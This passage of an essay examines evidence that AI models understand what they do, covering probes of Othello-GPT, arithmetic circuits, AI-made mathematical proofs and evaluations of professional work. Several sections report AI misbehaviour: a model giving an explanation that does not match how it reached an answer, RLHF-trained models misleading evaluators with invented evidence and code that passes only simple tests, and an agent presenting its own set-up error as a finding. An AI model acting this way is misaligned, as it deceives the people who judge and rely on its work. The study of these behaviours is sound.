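Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour, so you can't tell a disc's colour from who placed it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data included no board and no rules. The move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open on square C5, the rate was still 0.02%.

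The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but a slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify discs as "black" or "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to identify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for "black" and "white" can't account for that switch.

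The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Li compares the network to a crow that listens to people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal ones. Near its perch is a grid of seeds that matches the board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement, the crow must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

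*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar boards in seven language models trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. How a network maintains its board may be less elegant than the board itself. Beckmann and Queloz describe later work that found many local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The network also seems to rely less on the board in the last few moves, when shortcuts are enough.

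### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a model of this kind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect), even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force and then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the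 masses. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

The test may be somewhat unfair, because the orbits contain little information about a planet's own mass, which barely affects its path. But distance can be calculated directly from the positions, and three of the five formulas don't include it.

The team also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. A network that organises games by board should give the same label to two different games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71. Networks trained to output the board often got some squares wrong, but in ways that left the legal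 moves unchanged.

These results don't contradict Li's intervention, which showed that a network used its internal representation of the board to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether such a network would also use that representation for a new task, and it mostly didn't. Newton's law is valuable because it applies to tides and falling apples as well as planets, and a representation that a network can use for only one purpose is a much weaker kind of knowledge.

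### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The networks above were each trained on a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied general language models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from unrelated problems, such as "21 + 17 =", to find which components affected the answer. The components they identified in the 8-billion-parameter model accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems.

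A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the later layers then raise the scores of possible answers, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this. The team matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or leaves a particular remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but their effects add up. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers below 165, then 158 gets the highest total.

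When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model made mistakes because the rules gave the correct answer too small a boost, not because too few rules applied. The problems it got wrong matched slightly more rules than the problems it got right.

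Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". The models neither memorise each sum nor carry digits, and they lack the single carrying procedure that would count as a compact internal model of addition. However, these models read any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so they had no separate digits to carry. A model that reads digits one at a time or writes out its steps might add differently.

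In Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training and never replaced an earlier method. But the study starts at the earliest saved copy that was already good at arithmetic, so it can't show whether the ability first appeared suddenly.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most neurons in such a model take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many match a recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features led to a particular answer and drew the result as a graph, a method called circuit tracing. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as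 a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed Dallas activating Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activating Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore identified the state as an intermediate step, although a more direct shortcut was also active.

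They also found planning. When Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it," features for "rabbit" became active before it began the next line. Suppressing them at that point changed how the line ended. The team found such features in about half the poems they examined.

Claude adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise it, one route gives an estimate of around 92, another gives the last digit, 5, and a third gives the last two digits, 95. The combined result is 95. These routes look a lot like the overlapping rules in Llama.

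When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The tracing found a different method. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to produce answers by being trained to predict them. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the method it uses. A model's explanation of an answer it gave in one step is therefore weak evidence of how it got the answer, even if the explanation describes a correct method.

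A model can use the steps it writes before answering as input, so changing them can change the answer. The steps are not necessarily a complete record of the calculation.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three grades of it by what a network has to contain:

| Grade | What the network contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
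| Conceptual | One feature that links many descriptions of the same thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Links between features that represent facts, which may be updated as things change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | A compact circuit that produces the right answers for a whole class of cases | Modular addition |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active when the bridge is mentioned in different languages or shown in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote.

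The other findings fit these grades less neatly. The Dallas example belongs in the middle row, since it joins two facts. Arithmetic in Llama and Claude falls between memorising and principled understanding, because the rules cover sums that may not have been in the training data but no single principle unites them. Beckmann and Queloz note, however, that finding the last digit separately resembles part of what people do when they carry. The orbit network doesn't reach the principled grade for gravity, because it had no consistent law to apply.

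The top grade is easier to reach than it sounds, since even a pocket calculator contains a compact circuit for addition. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its method from examples, which is impressive, but it can only do modular addition. Krakauer and colleagues, who also want compressed internal descriptions, would ask whether it could adapt the method to a different problem. The result is good evidence that training on examples can produce a real procedure and not just a store of answers, but it is weak evidence of understanding in any broader sense.

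Beckmann and Queloz distinguish applying a principle learned in training from working out a new one when a problem calls for it. The modular addition circuit is evidence only of the first.

### How much researchers have traced

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even for those prompts, their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute network reproduces the model imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that a faithful description of the model seems to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", which is the opposite of a compressed description.

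Coverage is also narrow, as Berti and colleagues found for the abilities on Wei's list. Keller and Eisenmann conclude in their July 2026 review that these methods are still far from explaining everything language models do. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much weaker than the models that now write programs and prove theorems, and understanding a circuit for adding two-digit numbers does little to explain how those models find a proof.

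Another difficulty is that one model can use both good and bad methods for the same task, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". They describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parameters that matter only for a few inputs. The model got much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memory and more general procedures are partly separate, at least in the models tested.

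The methods can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly checks the form of a logical argument, and others that respond to whether its statements are plausible. The plausibility circuits sometimes override the logic circuit. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument of a similar form about fruit, although Beckmann and Queloz count both as valid. Finding the logic circuit therefore shows that the model can check an argument's form, but not that it will rely on that check for a given argument.

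## New results in mathematics and cryptography

Researchers have traced how a small model adds 36 and 59, but nobody has traced how a 2026 model finds a new proof. New proofs are still useful evidence, because a model can't recall an answer that nobody had. Block's objection to the lookup machine doesn't apply either, since no programmer could have put the answer in. A sceptic can still reply that the model only rearranged ideas from its training text.

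### The unit distance conjecture

If you put n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. A large grid has more such pairs per point if a longer distance counts as the unit. A distance of five grid steps, for example, occurs along the rows and columns and diagonally, as the long side of a right triangle with shorter sides 3 and 4. With well-chosen distances, the number of pairs per point keeps growing as the grid does, but very slowly. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, so the number of pairs per point would always grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

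OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model constructed larger and larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 25 even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it eventually outgrows anything the conjecture allows. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper has no human co-authors. One person prompted the model, two others checked the proof, and outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, also verified it.

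The model used existing tools from algebraic number theory, but apparently no one had applied them to this problem before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been more valuable than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need insights that carry over to other problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was more impressed. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), he calls the counterexample the first result an AI produced autonomously that is exciting in itself.

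### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places, so one can undo it locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first everywhere.

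In one dimension this is easy to prove, because the only such maps are straight lines. In two dimensions it is still an open question. Alpöge's map refutes it in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is (0, 0, −1/4), the second is (1, −3/2, 13/2), and the third is the second with the signs of x and y reversed. For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two outputs are −1.5 + 4.875 − 3.375 = 0 and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The map has no inverse, because the output (−1/4, 0, 0) could have come from any of the three points.

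Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the polynomials have degree seven, so their determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must vanish, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (The post gives 1,299 because of an arithmetic slip, and counts only the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.) Alpöge's map uses whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12, but even with that restriction there are about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try. Knowing which 16 terms to use would still leave about 10²² combinations of coefficients. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found simple properties that explain which terms appear, but couldn't explain the coefficients.

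When the blogger minimaxir (2026) showed the map to a range of models, seven confirmed the counterexample and five wrongly rejected it. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This suggests that the counterexample wasn't in that model's training text.

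### Why three points land on one

The formulas make the counterexample look like a miracle. Tao's post gives a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Take a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², and multiply them to get a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors, there are three ways to split it into a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, depending on which factor goes into L. The three points that Alpöge's map merges correspond to the three ways of splitting s²t − t³/4:

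| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

L and Q have five coefficients between them, and two conditions reduce this to three dimensions. One condition sets the resultant of L and Q to 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor, so this condition ensures that they don't share one. A small change to the coefficients therefore can't move a factor from L to Q, and near any one point the product determines L and Q. So the map has an inverse near each point, but not a global one.

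The other condition sets the coefficient of s²t in the product to 1. The counterexample works only if the resulting set of polynomials is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that it is for this choice, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

The explanation accounts for most of the 1,329 coincidences, and somebody could try the same construction with other polynomials. It doesn't show how Fable found the map. Anthropic published no chain of thought, so outsiders can't tell whether the model reached the formulas by splitting cubics or by some other route. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit had one copy of Fable write hints towards the answer and another copy follow them. This can produce a plausible route, but it may not be the original one, because the first copy already had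 the result.

### What Lean checks

The Jacobian map takes a few minutes to check, but a long proof can take experts months. A proof assistant checks proofs mechanically. The best known is Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proving them in steps that follow fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one defines "even" as twice a whole number, writes the two numbers as 2m and 2n, and justifies 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) by the distributive law. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and proved theorems.

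Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof from an AI. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as written in Lean? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? The first question needs human judgement. If a file defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept any claim about all primes, because there would be no exceptions.

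Bugs in proof checkers are also a concern. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding faults in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a fault instead of writing the proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

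Lean checks a proof written as code, which may not match the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The company checked the proof in Lean and also published a written version. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the written proof doesn't match the Lean version. The theorem is still true, but the Lean check doesn't show whether the written argument works.

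The kernel also accepts any valid proof, whether its author understood it, copied it or found it by chance. It does reject text that only looks like a proof, the kind of imitation that failed in the March 2025 olympiad test. But a model that can run Lean while it works can discard its failed attempts, so a correct final file shows that the model and checker are reliable together. The model might still make many mistakes on its own.

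### Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis

The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, says that even when a wave focuses into a high peak at one moment, its average over a stretch of time is better behaved. OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the company's models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. Mathematicians can use a theorem like this in other proofs before anyone has explained its own.

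The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under those probabilities by at most about √n, times a slowly growing factor. Up to a trillion, the expected number is 37,607,950,281 and the actual number is 37,607,912,018. The difference is about 38,000, well below √n, which is a million. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros, apart from some trivial ones, would all lie on one line.

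Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. By October an AI had proved that no non-trivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to about n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the full hypothesis is true.

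On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, of the full Riemann Hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers related functions. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof.

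*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years. Claude had expert help. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's account of months of repeated work guided by Alpöge, in contrast to the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, but we can't tell from it how much of the strategy came from each.

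### An attack, and some records

Cryptography tests models differently, because success means breaking something that experts tried to make unbreakable. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The model worked for 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to the news site PostQuantum.com.

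By contrast, AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explains in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Elliptic curves are curves such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are both fractions. From a few such points they can calculate others. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to produce all the rest, leaving aside a finite set. Between August and November 2026, the searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and these records don't settle the question.

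A new result, a new method and an explanation are different achievements. The rank records are new results from an old method. The unit distance proof applied known tools where apparently nobody had used them before, which is close to a new method for that problem. The Jacobian counterexample came without an explanation at first, but one followed within days. The result on the Riemann hypothesis has no explanation yet, so mathematicians can't say which of its methods are new.

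### Readable proofs and new ideas

Many mathematicians say they want the explanation most. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". In *AI成为“数学高手”，数学界为何喜忧参半？* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, Dong Bin of Peking University describes most of OpenAI's October manuscripts as hard to read and painful to verify. OpenAI released 722 of them, withdrew three the next day and revised 14, because of a sign error in work related to the Hodge conjecture.

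Terence Tao had raised a more specific worry shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof. In a September post, Tao (2026) argued that the problem matters mainly for the advances that come from working on it, since engineers already simulate fluids well. An AI solution in the wrong form could settle the problem without providing the ideas mathematicians had hoped to find, and they might then lose their reason to work on it.

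Some AI-assisted proofs are readable, however. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from the same day by how "digested" they are. The first, on a simpler set of fluid equations, has a proof that people can read. The second, a stronger Navier–Stokes result, has a clear general strategy but needs a properly written proof. The Riemann proof ranks last. Experts have also worked through October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and one called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

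Opinions differ on whether the proofs also contain new ideas. Tian Ye of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Zhang and Zhao that AI has quickly summarised and built on existing knowledge and that new ideas have emerged in the process, though this is far from all of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect to find new ideas in the Riemann proof. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct its ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

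### Is recombining the literature enough?

There is good evidence that the models rely heavily on earlier work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao (2026) explains that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's September results on fluids followed an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In a dispute that goes beyond the use of published work, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

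In one sense, though, every proof recombines earlier work. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's library, so each step relies on Mathlib's definitions and theorems, Lean's rules or earlier steps. The same would be true of a human proof translated into Lean, so this kind of recombination is no more evidence against Claude's understanding than against any mathematician's.

A more specific objection is that the model tries combinations until one works. Blind trial can't explain the Jacobian map, given 10⁵⁰³ candidates, so something must have narrowed the search. That might have been an idea about structure, a learned sense of which steps tend to work, or a hint from Alpöge. Mathematicians also rely on a learned sense of what is promising. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped to assess the unit distance proof, told Scientific American that AIs can also explore difficult approaches for longer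 "without getting overwhelmed". Stamina isn't understanding, but when a person solves a problem, we don't usually treat their stamina as evidence that they didn't understand it.

One could instead require a new concept that others build on. Riemann's 1859 link between prime numbers and the zeros of the zeta function passes that test, and so does Elkies's technique on a smaller scale. Most mathematical papers, including many good ones, would fail because they apply known methods to new problems. The test is therefore a poor way to decide whether somebody understands mathematics, though it is reasonable for identifying exceptional work.

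Human mathematicians can usually say which step of their proof is crucial and why it works, but the written version of the Riemann proof makes neither clear. A readable proof can still be wrong, though. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

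## Professional work and human judges

The proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a false step, however well the proof reads. Most professional work has no such checker, so a client, editor or colleague has to judge it, usually in far less time than it took to produce. A model could get better at seeming right without getting better at the work. Two experiments on small, long-obsolete models showed that this can happen.

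### Learning to sound like ChatGPT

In early 2023 several teams trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. (Ties count towards that figure, so ChatGPT may still have won more comparisons than it lost.)

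Benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31, and the LLaMA models scored:

| Extra training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers of the same kind as the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mixture made the models worse at the test but taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can't tell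 that it's wrong. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends, so replacing the crowd workers with a model wouldn't have solved the problem.

The last row of the table shows that imitation can pass on an ability if the examples cover it. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 later passed on reasoning ability in this way. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and reported in January 2025 that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so an authoritative tone can't raise the score. Most of the examples contained the working as well as the answer, and the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Both probably helped, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

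### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how post-training on people's preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects the people who judge a model's outputs. The researchers used two tasks with known answers to compare the judges' approval with correctness.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two different rewards, one that predicted people's judgements of similar arguments and one that predicted the preferences of chatbot users in general.

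In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. A pilot study had found that such students write about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
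|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

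The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, evaluators accepted the trained model's program and rejected the original model's, although the trained model's passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58%.

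A model can mislead people without intending to. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, and here a convincing wrong answer earned as much as a right one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators would have caught more mistakes with an hour per program, though people often do judge work in a few minutes.

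### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole jobs, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

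Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The agents mostly lacked both polish and competence, and their failures were rarely subtle. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or malformed parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one required, and in another project a house's appearance changed between views.

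By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 had reached an automation rate of 41.3%, or about a hundred projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. The automation rate gives no credit for nearly acceptable work, so it can make steady progress look abrupt, much as exact match does. Even in 2025, direct comparisons between agents showed differences that the automation rate missed. The agents' ratings from these comparisons imply that evaluators would have preferred Manus's work to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64% of the time, although both agents failed nearly every project.

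The newer agents may do better work, or they may be better at getting evaluators to accept it. The evaluations in the 2025 study took 11 minutes on average. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The team expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

Good style is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because it can't hide a missing file or an unplayable game. Judges may still miss faults that a client wouldn't notice either, such as a building code violation in a floor plan that matches the sketch and looks professional. The index measures whether clients would accept the work, which is what a freelancer gets paid for, and some of the human work may have hidden faults too.

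### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research group Epoch AI applies a stricter standard to a narrower range of work, its own. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round of tests, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports, building data tools and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the context of a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help.

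In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the job. The criteria they met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the two models produced.

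In one case that shows the difference between polish and competence, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled, because the mistake was visible only in the experiment's set-up.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

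In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for replacing human judges with models.

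### Research whose answer the model hasn't seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's October test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The human method used for comparison, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The test requires models that have never read about this method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

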